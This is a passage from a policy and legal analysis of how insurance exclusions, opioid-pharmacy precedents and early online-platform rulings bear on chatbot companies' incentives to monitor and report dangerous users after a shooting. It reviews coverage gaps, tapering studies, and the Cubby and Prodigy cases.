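An insurer has a financial reason to care about users' privacy only if users can sue over it. An insurer that covers both privacy suits and suits over deaths has some reason to balance the two risks, and it may want the company to delete ordinary chats that hackers could steal. But because awards for deaths are usually much larger, the insurer would tend to favor reporting in doubtful cases.

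### The generative-AI exclusions

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy could still cover a data breach involving an AI system, and an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, could cover a software failure. This "silent" cover worries insurers because they may have to pay for a risk they never priced.

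Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the basic policy most businesses buy. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Form CG 40 48, whose wording appears in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The third is for policies covering only products and completed work.

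An insurer that chose the narrower form would still cover a chatbot company for a user's suicide or a shooting, but perhaps not for wrongly exposing a user's secrets. Such a gap would slightly encourage the company to stay silent about what users tell it. The broad form removes both kinds of cover.

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk's definition includes any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". ChatGPT clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the exclusion applies when an employee reads a threat and decides not to call the police. The company could argue that the employee's decision caused the harm, and the insurer could reply that the employee would not have had a threat to read without the chatbot.

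Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. In 2025 W. R. Berkley proposed an "absolute" exclusion that would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. It would apply to several kinds of policy, including directors' and errors-and-omissions cover. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators that year to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly asking regulators to let them use the Verisk forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and most business clients had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are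 Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

But the exclusions are optional, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many policies contain one. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market in September in which most insurers' policies still did not address AI. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers are adopting the forms.

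AI companies could easily find themselves uninsured against lawsuits over deaths. Errors-and-omissions and directors' policies commonly exclude bodily injury, on the assumption that general liability insurance covers it. If the general liability policy excludes generative AI, the company may have no coverage for a suit over a user's suicide, even if it holds all three policies.

The exclusions may also influence whether courts impose a duty, because one of the *Rowland* factors is whether insurance for the risk is available, common and affordable. OpenAI could tell a California judge that insurers are withdrawing this coverage. Plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI can afford to pay without insurance, and that a clear ruling on duty would make the risk easier for insurers to price.

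### Why chatbots are hard to insure

Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said in October 2025 that insurers lacked the capacity to cover AI model providers. He was worried about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (Criddle and Harris, 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Insurers can absorb large losses if they are unrelated, because when one client has a bad year, the others usually don't. But many businesses build their products on the same few AI models, so one flaw can produce claims from all of them at once.

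If an insurer has n similar clients, the loss for each has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two clients' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If an insurer has 100 clients whose losses are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of its average loss per client is 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single client's loss. The insurer can then predict its average loss quite well. If the correlation between any two clients' losses is 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.51σ, and even with a million clients it would not fall below 0.5σ. The insurer would then need a large reserve for a bad year and would have to charge clients for keeping it.

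Insurers also have little experience to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. That is a useful start, but the headline categories, deepfakes and copyright, are little help in estimating how often a chatbot company will have to pay for a user's suicide or an attack. Courts have not settled whether the company owes a duty in such cases.

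### How OpenAI and Anthropic are covered

OpenAI bought up to $300 million of insurance against new kinds of AI risk with Aon's help, people familiar with the policy told Criddle and Harris. Another person said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the coverage fell far short of the potential losses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). If each of the 41 Tumbler Ridge suits cost OpenAI a hypothetical $10 million, the total would be $410 million, not counting any payments to the families in San Francisco or to *The New York Times*. The policy might not cover those suits.

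OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the investor funds OpenAI could draw on at about $60 billion. OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself.

Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). EconoFact, which publishes explainers on economic policy, notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic is paying directly. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given some indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, without any cap. This makes Anthropic's role similar to an insurer's for those parties.

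In documents filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company also warned that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, and that one insurer or even the whole industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The warning is consistent with what brokers had been saying for a year, but it does not show that Anthropic expects a disaster, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' suits.

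The worst cases in the filing involve dangerous weapons and AI acting on its own. A suit over one user's death is a much smaller risk. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a $50 million judgment would be roughly half a day's revenue. Anthropic was losing money, but it could pay such a judgment without an insurer.

A company that pays its own claims bears the full expected loss, so in the example of the $5 million review team, it would keep the whole $10 million saving. Limited insurance should therefore make OpenAI and Anthropic more careful to prevent deaths. But it also gives them a stronger incentive to report harmless users, and it means that outsiders check their safeguards less.

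The incentive is weaker for a small company that cannot pay a large judgment. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets runs a companion app and faces the same risks. A $50 million judgment would bankrupt it, but it can't lose more than it has. Reviewers would therefore save it only 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million, so it would not hire them. A law requiring such companies to carry insurance could help if insurers were willing to sell it.

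Anthropic has a legal reason to consider users' privacy, even if they never sue. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But users cannot sue to enforce this obligation, so compliance depends mostly on the directors.

### Specialist AI policies

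While some insurers are excluding AI, others sell policies designed for it. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for underperforming AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. Armilla first tests a client's AI tool, and the policy can pay if the tool later performs much worse than it did in the tests. This suits a business whose customer-service chatbot starts giving wrong answers, but it does not solve OpenAI's problem with a user who is planning an attack, because the chatbot can perform as well with that user as it did in the tests.

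The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must pass outside tests and an audit. The standard deals mainly with AI agents that businesses use, and its controls include logging what an agent does and flagging risky outputs for human review. Those controls would give a company more records of its users' conversations, but they are meant to catch the software's mistakes rather than to determine whether a user is dangerous enough to report.

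It is not publicly known whether any insurer has asked OpenAI or Anthropic to monitor users or report them to the police, because insurance contracts and negotiations are usually confidential. When explaining its changes, OpenAI has credited mental health experts, law enforcement specialists and Canadian ministers, but not insurers. The timing also makes the new exclusions a less likely cause of OpenAI's early changes, since it launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, nine days before the reports of its limited cover and about three months before the Verisk forms took effect. An insurer could still have raised the subject privately when OpenAI was buying or renewing a policy.

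### Can insurers act as regulators? The case of cyber insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can sometimes regulate behavior better than governments, because they collect data on losses from many clients and lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can also compete by offering lower premiums. It may lose clients if it demands useless safeguards, a risk that regulators don't face.

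Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more skeptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Safety research is expensive, and an insurer's competitors may copy the results. It is often cheaper for the insurer to raise the premium, cap the payout or exclude the risk. An insurer also has no reason to prevent harm that its policy does not cover.

Cyber insurance is a good test because insurers faced a similar problem: a new technology, few records of past losses, and attacks that could hit many clients at once. At first, they sold cover based on short questionnaires. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised prices and began to insist on particular safeguards, especially multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many companies adopted this useful protection sooner than they otherwise would have, which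 is decent evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument.

But the insurers mostly relied on what clients told them. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had claimed to use multifactor authentication widely but used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to let Travelers cancel its policy. Travelers had found the problem only after the attack.

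*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers "discipline risk rather than merely price it". It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the system through which pilots and others report aviation safety problems. For chatbots, such a database could show how often flagged users go on to hurt someone, the figure that insurers and AI companies most need. It would also have to describe people's crises without revealing who they are.

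Insurance can make safety worse. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers, often chosen from an insurer's approved list, frequently run the investigation and discourage technical experts from putting their findings in writing, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. Victims then learn less about how to prevent the next attack. After Tumbler Ridge, a lawyer defending a chatbot company could likewise discourage its reviewers from putting their recommendations in writing, which would make it harder to learn which warnings had been right.

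Insurers may also struggle to repeat their success with multifactor authentication. An insurer can fairly easily check whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in. It can also count a chatbot company's reviewers, but it can't easily tell whether they correctly distinguish a threat from a story. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. If insurers start to make demands of chatbot companies, they will probably ask for things they can check, such as a written policy on threats, fast review or a contact at the police. A company could meet those demands by reporting more people without getting better at choosing whom to report.

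Abraham and Schwarcz's argument fits AI better so far, since excluding a risk is one of the responses they predicted from insurers. This may not hold for smaller companies, which cannot self-insure and may need proof of insurance to win business customers.

### Insurance for a threat the company knew about

A general liability policy may not cover a company that ignored a threat, even if the policy has no AI exclusion. These policies usually cover an "occurrence", which they define as an accident. Insurers have used this definition to avoid paying for large groups of lawsuits, and courts have often agreed with them.

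In *The Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. Actavis* (2017), a California appeals court held that insurers did not have to defend drug makers against suits over opioid marketing, because the suits alleged a deliberate campaign. A federal judge applied similar reasoning to the drug distributor McKesson in 2022, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the decision in 2024. A Delaware court then ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against suits over young people's use of social media, which also alleged deliberate choices. In each case, the court focused on whether the company had meant to do what it did, even if it had not meant to hurt anyone.

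Chatbot companies have a helpful precedent in the California Supreme Court's *Liberty Surplus Insurance v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction* (2018). A construction company's employee had sexually abused a 13-year-old student at a school where the company was working, and the student sued the company for carelessly hiring and supervising the employee. The court held that the abuse could count as an accident from the company's point of view, although the employee acted deliberately. OpenAI could likewise argue that Van Rootselaar's attack was an accident from its point of view, even if its staff were careless in June 2025.

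That argument would weaken as the plaintiffs' evidence improved. If they proved that reviewers had recognized a credible threat and that executives had rejected a report to avoid bad publicity, an insurer could argue that the company had deliberately stayed silent. California also bars insurance for an insured's willful acts, though not for carelessness, and a manager who thought an attack unlikely would probably not have acted willfully. But insurers can't pay punitive damages in California, so a company found to have consciously disregarded people's safety would have to pay those damages itself.

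The evidence that makes a company liable can therefore also cause it to lose its insurance coverage. This gives an insured company that has already read a threat another reason to report it. But it also gives an insured company that hasn't started looking for threats a reason to hesitate, since failing to notice a danger is easier to describe as an accident than deciding to ignore one.

Claims about a product's design may be even harder to insure. If a family alleges that OpenAI deliberately built ChatGPT to keep vulnerable people talking, the complaint resembles the ones against Meta, and an insurer could refuse to pay even for OpenAI's lawyers. If the complaint is about a careless reviewer, the insurer might still have to provide a defense.

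An insurer could accept the families' suits but dispute coverage of British Columbia's claim for the cost of a new school. In *Acuity v. Masters Pharmaceutical* (2022), the Ohio Supreme Court held that an insurer did not have to defend a drug distributor against local governments seeking compensation for their own spending on the opioid crisis. The policy covered damages "because of bodily injury", and the court found the link between the governments' costs and any particular injury too loose. British Columbia has a stronger case for that link, because its costs follow from one attack with known victims.

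## Pharmacies and opioid prescriptions

The governments that sued drug makers and distributors over the opioid crisis also sued pharmacies. They accused the big chains of filling prescriptions that the chains' own records showed were suspicious. Filling a bad prescription may feed an addiction, but refusing a good one leaves someone in severe pain without medicine. Chatbot companies face a similar choice over flagged conversations, but pharmacies have faced it for longer, and there is some evidence of what happens to patients who lose their medicine.

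### The pharmacist's traditional duties

American courts traditionally required little of pharmacists beyond filling prescriptions accurately. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker can normally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, because the doctor examines the patient, chooses the drug and explains its risks. Most courts applied similar reasoning to pharmacists, who usually know less about the patient than the doctor.

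In *McKee v. American Home Products* (1989), a woman who had taken an addictive appetite suppressant for ten years sued the pharmacists who had supplied it without warning her. The Washington Supreme Court held that pharmacists must fill prescriptions accurately and watch for obvious errors in them, but do not have to question the doctor's judgment or warn customers about side effects.

A pharmacy can have a duty to warn when it knows that a drug is dangerous for a particular customer. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a Walmart pharmacy knew about a customer's allergies and knew that the painkiller her doctor had prescribed was dangerous for people with those allergies. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had to warn her or her doctor.

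In *Sanchez v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), the Nevada Supreme Court held that pharmacies owed no duty to two men hit by a driver whose opioid purchases they had been warned about. A Nevada task force had written to the pharmacies that the woman had obtained some 4,500 opioid pills from 13 of them in a year. A year after the letter, she drove into the men, allegedly while under the influence of prescription drugs, and killed one. The court reasoned that the pharmacies had no relationship with the men and could not have identified them in advance. OpenAI could make the same argument about the victims in Tumbler Ridge.

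### The federal duty to refuse

Federal drug law requires more of pharmacists for controlled substances, such as opioids. The prescription must serve a legitimate medical purpose. Under the federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR), the doctor is primarily responsible for ensuring this, "but a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription."

The regulation punishes a pharmacist who "knowingly" fills an invalid prescription. According to FDA Law Blog's *Identifying and Resolving Red Flags* (2022), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has widened this in its rulings to cover a pharmacist who "knows or has reason to know" that a prescription is invalid. The DEA also expects pharmacies to resolve any "red flags" before handing over the drug. These typically include a customer who has driven a long way, pays cash for an expensive drug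 or wants a refill early, and a doctor who prescribes the same combination of drugs to everyone. The pharmacist might resolve them by phoning the doctor or asking about the diagnosis.

A pharmacy that ignores red flags can lose its license to sell controlled drugs, even if nobody can show that a customer was harmed. In 2012 the DEA revoked the registrations of two CVS stores in Florida after finding that they had filled prescriptions with red flags that no pharmacist could have resolved.

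When a prescription raises a red flag, a pharmacy must either take and document steps to resolve it or refuse to fill the prescription, according to a 2025 DEA order that quotes a federal appeals court. Refusing is enough to comply, so it is the easier choice for a busy pharmacist who can't know whether an investigator will later accept her notes.

Pharmacists also complain that the standard is vague. Brushwood, in *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"*, objects that DEA has never put the phrase into a regulation or explained how to recognize or resolve a red flag, so pharmacists have to work this out from cases against other pharmacists. State law gives some guidance. Florida law, for example, directs pharmacists to look for overuse, duplicate treatments, dangerous interactions and abuse, as DEA noted in its order against Gulf Med Pharmacy. But a cancer patient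 who travels to a distant specialist can raise the same red flags as someone who plans to sell the pills.

### Prescription databases

A customer who uses several pharmacies can hide a pattern of prescriptions from each of them. States therefore run prescription drug monitoring programs, databases that record who prescribed, supplied and received each controlled drug. A witness in a DEA case testified that Texas pharmacists must both check the state's database and resolve red flags.

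The economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey compared states' programs in 2018, using records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. Signs of misuse, such as patients collecting opioids from many doctors, fell in states that required prescribers to check the database. Programs that made checking optional had no clear effect. Collecting data about everyone may achieve little unless somebody has to look at it. The Raines make the same complaint about OpenAI's 377 flags.

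Police can also obtain records that these databases collect for safety. Oregon's law required investigators to get a court order before seeing its database, but the DEA demanded records with subpoenas that no judge had approved. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement.

AI companies have no comparable shared database of dangerous users. One might have helped in Van Rootselaar's case if, as OpenAI says, she was turning to another AI tool. But a user flagged by mistake on one chatbot would then face the consequences on all of them, and the police would have an obvious place to look for information about users.

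### Lake and Trumbull Counties against the chains

Thousands of local governments and others sued over the opioid crisis, and federal judges gathered most of the federal cases in Cleveland. For the first trial of pharmacies there, the court chose claims by two Ohio counties, Lake and Trumbull, against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart.

The counties alleged that the pharmacy chains helped cause the opioid epidemic by filling prescriptions "without controls in place to stop the distribution of those that were illicitly prescribed," as quoted in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024). They said pharmacies supplied about 80 million painkillers in Trumbull County alone between 2012 and 2016, or about 400 per resident. They argued that the chains could have used their own dispensing records to identify suspicious doctors and customers, but failed to analyze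 the data properly or give pharmacists the results.

The counties sued for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Under this claim, they did not have to prove which prescription had harmed which person. They could also ask for money to fix the problem (abatement) rather than compensation for past losses.

In November 2021 the jury found all three chains liable. In August 2022 Judge Dan Polster ordered them to pay $650.6 million over 15 years. Fierce Healthcare's *Federal appeals court axes $650M opioid judgment against CVS, Walmart and Walgreens* reports that Trumbull's share was $344 million and Lake's was $306 million. According to Court News Ohio, the counties were to spend the money on treating addiction and training first responders, among other things. Polster also ordered the chains to improve their checks on prescriptions.

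The chains appealed, arguing among other things that they had only minimal duties to screen prescriptions. The federal government told the appeals court that this argument was wrong, according to Law360's *Trumbull County, OH, et al v. Purdue Pharma L.P., et al*. But the appeal depended on whether Ohio's product liability statute had abolished this kind of nuisance claim, a question the federal judges referred to the Supreme Court of Ohio.

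On December 10, 2024, the Supreme Court of Ohio held that state law had abolished the counties' public nuisance claims against the pharmacies. The legislature had abolished all common-law product liability claims in 2005, and it later amended the definition so that such claims "also" include any public nuisance claim over the sale or distribution of a product. The counties argued that their claims concerned how pharmacies dispensed drugs, not how they sold them. The majority saw no real difference, reasoning that a pharmacist who dispenses a drug for money is selling it. Two justices dissented in part because they thought the statute abolished only claims for compensation, and the counties had asked for abatement.

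In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2025), decided on January 31, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit canceled the award and the order to improve checks, and sent the case back to the trial court. Neither appellate court decided whether the chains had behaved properly. The counties lost because they had brought a type of claim that Ohio no longer allows.

Pharmacies have fared worse under California law. In August 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance there by filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. The company later settled with the city for $230 million.

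The Ohio ruling also complicates the common strategy of asking courts to classify ChatGPT as a product. In a state with a statute like Ohio's, that classification could bar a city or county from suing for public nuisance, leaving only the product claims the statute permits.

### The settlements and their monitoring duties

By the time the chains won in Ohio, they had settled most of the other cases. In late 2022 they agreed to pay states and local governments almost $14 billion over up to 15 years: about $5.7 billion from Walgreens, $5 billion from CVS and $3.1 billion from Walmart. They also agreed to monitor, report on and share data about suspicious opioid prescriptions. The settlements list red flags for pharmacists to check, and require the companies to train staff and review doctors whose prescribing looks suspicious.

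The verdict may therefore have helped produce lasting changes even though it was later overturned. The chains could not know in 2022 that they would win two years later, and they faced similar suits across the country. An early ruling against OpenAI could also lead to lasting changes, even if a higher court eventually reversed it.

The federal government brought its own cases under the Controlled Substances Act. Walmart settled on August 28, 2026 (CBS News, *Walmart settles Justice Department lawsuit over unlawfully dispensing opioids*), agreeing to pay $50 million (Law360, *Walmart Pays $50M To End DOJ's Suit Over Opioid Crisis*). CVS followed in October, agreeing to pay $315 million and add further safeguards (Durkin Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). Durkin Richer puts total opioid settlements with drug makers, wholesalers, pharmacies and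 others over the past decade at more than $50 billion.

The Justice Department alleged that CVS understaffed its pharmacies and rewarded speed, so pharmacists filled prescriptions quickly without checking them. CVS denied wrongdoing and said it had trained its pharmacists well. If the allegation is true, it is a good argument for liability, because a company that profits from every sale and pays nothing for a bad one has little reason to give its staff time to check prescriptions.

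The table sets changes at the three chains beside the events around them.

| Date | Enforcement, guidelines and suits | Change by the pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DEA revokes two CVS stores' registrations | |
| 2013 | Walgreens agrees to pay $80 million to settle DEA's claims | Walgreens introduces a checklist for opioid prescriptions |
| March 2016 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues a guideline urging caution with opioids | |
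| 2017 | The Cherokee Nation sues all three chains in April | In September CVS announces a seven-day limit on some first prescriptions in the drug plans it manages |
| May 2018 | Many more suits are under way in Cleveland | Walmart announces a seven-day limit on first prescriptions for short-term pain |
| November 2021 | The Ohio jury finds the chains liable | |
| Late 2022 | Polster has awarded $650.6 million | The chains agree to the national monitoring terms |
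| October 2026 | CVS settles with the Justice Department | CVS agrees to more safeguards |

Walgreens' checklist came four years before the Cherokee Nation's suit, so the DEA's investigation is its most likely cause. The cause of the seven-day limits is less clear, because they followed both the CDC's guideline and the early suits. Walmart presented its limit as a way of following the guideline. Only the 2022 terms clearly resulted from the lawsuits, because the chains accepted them to end the cases.

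### Refused prescriptions

After Walgreens introduced its checklist, pharmacists began phoning doctors to ask about diagnoses and treatment plans. The American Medical Association objected in 2013 that such calls interfered with medical practice. Patients with chronic pain complained that pharmacists turned them away or supplied less than their doctors had prescribed. No reliable national count exists of refusals or of mistaken refusals.

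In 2020, some of these patients filed class actions against Walgreens, CVS and Costco, alleging that the pharmacies' opioid policies discriminated against disabled people. The claim is hard to win because a pharmacy can reply that it treats every large opioid prescription alike, whether or not the customer is disabled. An ordinary negligence claim is not much easier, because a patient would have to show that the pharmacist had a duty to fill the prescription and was careless to refuse it, even though federal law required caution.

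A doctor may have a better claim against a pharmacy than a patient does. Anthony Mimms, a pain specialist in Indiana, sued CVS for defamation, alleging that its employees had told his patients he was under investigation or ran a "pill mill". A jury awarded him about $1 million, but a federal appeals court set the verdict aside in 2018 and ordered a new trial. Such suits give a pharmacy a reason to watch what its staff say about a doctor, but not much reason to fill his patients' prescriptions.

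In the threshold model used earlier for police reports, the pharmacy loses almost nothing from a false alarm, only a few dollars of profit and perhaps a customer. The patient endures the pain and withdrawal symptoms and has to look for another pharmacy.

### What happens when patients get less

The best-known evidence of harm concerns patients whose doses fell. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, 2021) used insurance and pharmacy records from 2008 to 2019 to follow 113,618 American adults who had been on a stable, fairly high dose of opioids for a year. They counted a patient as tapered if the average daily dose fell by at least 15% during the following months. They compared hospital and emergency visits after a taper with visits in periods without one, adjusting for differences between patients.

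| Events per 100 patients per year | Without a taper | After a taper | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 5.5 | 9.3 | 1.68 |
| Mental health crisis | 3.3 | 7.6 | 2.28 |

Patients whose doses were cut faster had worse outcomes. For each increase of 10 percentage points in the fastest monthly dose cut, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 9% higher and the rate of mental health crises was 18% higher.

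The taper may not have caused all of these large differences. Doctors may reduce the dose because a patient is already misusing the drug or becoming unstable, and such patients are more likely to end up in the hospital anyway. Agnoli told Tracy (2021), in *Dose Tapering in Patients Prescribed Long-Term Opioids*, that there might be risk factors the team had not measured, and that the data did not separate forced tapers from voluntary ones. The "overdose" category also included alcohol intoxication and withdrawal, which is an expected result of cutting the dose, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021).

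Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tried to address the problem of unstable patients. They excluded anyone whose records showed signs of misuse or addiction, and analyzed the rest as if in a trial that assigned patients to a stable dose, a taper or a sudden stop. Over less than a year, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an overdose or a suicidal episode, compared with 1.10% of those whose doctors tapered the dose. The difference, 0.15 percentage points before rounding, is about one extra event per 670 patients. Among patients on the highest doses, the difference was 0.39 points.

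When a pharmacist refuses to fill an opioid prescription, the patient is more likely to stop suddenly than to taper. Larochelle and colleagues estimated a 1.28% risk of opioid overdose or suicide after a sudden stop, a third higher than on a stable dose. However, few patients in the study stopped suddenly, and the result is consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk to a much larger increase.

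Other studies disagree about whether tapering harms patients. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, found that overdoses and mental health crises were each still more than 50% more frequent in the second year after a taper began than they had been in the same patients before it. A study from British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, found no link between tapering and overdose among patients without an opioid addiction, though most of them were on lower doses. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that less medicine is always safer. In its revised guideline, the CDC (2022) acknowledged that both high doses and stopping them carry serious risks. How much harm a typical taper does remains uncertain.

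### Was liability responsible?

Lawsuits against pharmacies cannot explain most of these tapers. The data in the two large American studies end in 2018 and 2019, before the Ohio verdict, and they record falling doses rather than pharmacists' refusals to fill prescriptions. Larochelle and colleagues trace many of the reductions to the CDC's 2016 guideline, which some states and health systems turned into strict limits with few exceptions. The guideline had recommended tapering only when the harms outweighed the benefits for the patient.

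Doctors also feared prison. Before *Ruan v. United States* (2022), some federal courts allowed juries to convict a doctor who sincerely believed that a prescription was proper. In *Ruan*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be.

The national totals also suggest that the verdict did not cause the decline in opioid prescriptions. Pharmacies filled about 255 million in 2012 and 143 million in 2020, a fall of 44% before any jury had ruled against a pharmacy chain. The threat of suits may have contributed after 2017, but new limits, prosecutions and a general change of opinion about opioids also contributed.

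A different settlement provides the clearest example of harm from liability. In 2022 three large drug distributors agreed to pay about $21 billion and to limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy could order. Bloomberg News reported the next year that the distributors kept the limits secret from pharmacies, and that some patients could not get medicines for anxiety or attention disorders. Those drugs had little to do with the opioid suits. The limits were blunt partly because distributors never meet patients and so cannot tell a pharmacy with many sick customers from one that supplies dealers.

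### How chatbots differ

Pharmacies had three advantages that chatbot companies lack. Federal law already required them to refuse illegitimate prescriptions, whereas the Tumbler Ridge families have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had any duty to act. Pharmacies also work with structured data, so a computer can count pills, compare dates and measure how far a customer lives from the doctor, but no similar calculation can show whether a paragraph about a shooting is a plan or a short story. Finally, a licensed pharmacist at the counter can question the customer or phone the doctor, while an OpenAI reviewer has normally never met the user and can phone only the police.

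Even with these advantages, pharmacies turned away people who needed their medicine. A chatbot company under similar pressure would probably make more mistakes. The harm from those mistakes would depend on how the company intervened. Showing a helpline to a novelist does much less harm than refusing morphine to a cancer patient, but sending armed officers to the novelist's home could do more.

DEA asks whether a pharmacist had "reason to know", so a pharmacy cannot protect itself by ignoring its own records. A similar test would be worth applying to chatbot companies because it would discourage wilful blindness. The documentation rule is useful too. A pharmacist who looks into a red flag and fills the prescription must write down why, which gives her some protection if she turns out to be wrong. Chatbot reviewers, by contrast, currently have an incentive to write down as little as possible.

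The DEA's rule, though, does not require the same explanation when a pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription. A better rule for chatbots would require the company to record its reason whether or not it reports a user, and give it similar protection for either decision if the reason was sound. An auditor could then check whether the company was reporting harmless people to protect itself. Pain patients had no such auditor, and their lawsuits were a poor substitute for one.

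## Online platforms: the Prodigy ruling, child abuse images and Apple

Unlike pharmacies, online services in the early 1990s had a legal reason not to look at what their customers were doing. Two court rulings in New York created that reason, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove it.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold access to online forums and publications, including a newsletter called Rumorville, which allegedly defamed a competitor. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter and had hired an independent company to run the forum that carried it. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), Judge Peter Leisure compared CompuServe to a library or bookstore, which can't feasibly check everything it carries. It would be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statements. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, so CompuServe won.

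Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It used software to screen out offensive words and employed people to enforce its rules. In October 1994 an unknown user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued, and in May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain held that Prodigy could be liable for the posts as a publisher, like a newspaper. RCFP's *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* reports that he distinguished Prodigy from services that resemble a library because it used human monitors and automated systems. He ruled this way even though users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than Prodigy's staff could read. The accusation was close to the truth, since the brokerage's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.

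Ain rejected the fear that his ruling would make services give up moderation. He thought customers would pay enough for a cleaner service to cover the extra liability. That may be true of a service that removes swearing, which every customer can see, but few people choose a chatbot because it can detect other users planning a murder.

OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases resembles Prodigy's, because its monitoring is part of the case against it. But Prodigy faced liability for posts that its employees might not have read, while OpenAI's employees had read Van Rootselaar's messages. Even CompuServe might have lost on those facts. The lawyer Mike Godwin pointed out at the time that *Cubby* did not settle whether a service's operator was liable if it knew about a harmful message.

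### What Section 230 changed

Under Section 230, no online service can be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. With these protections, Prodigy could have moderated its boards without becoming liable for what it missed.

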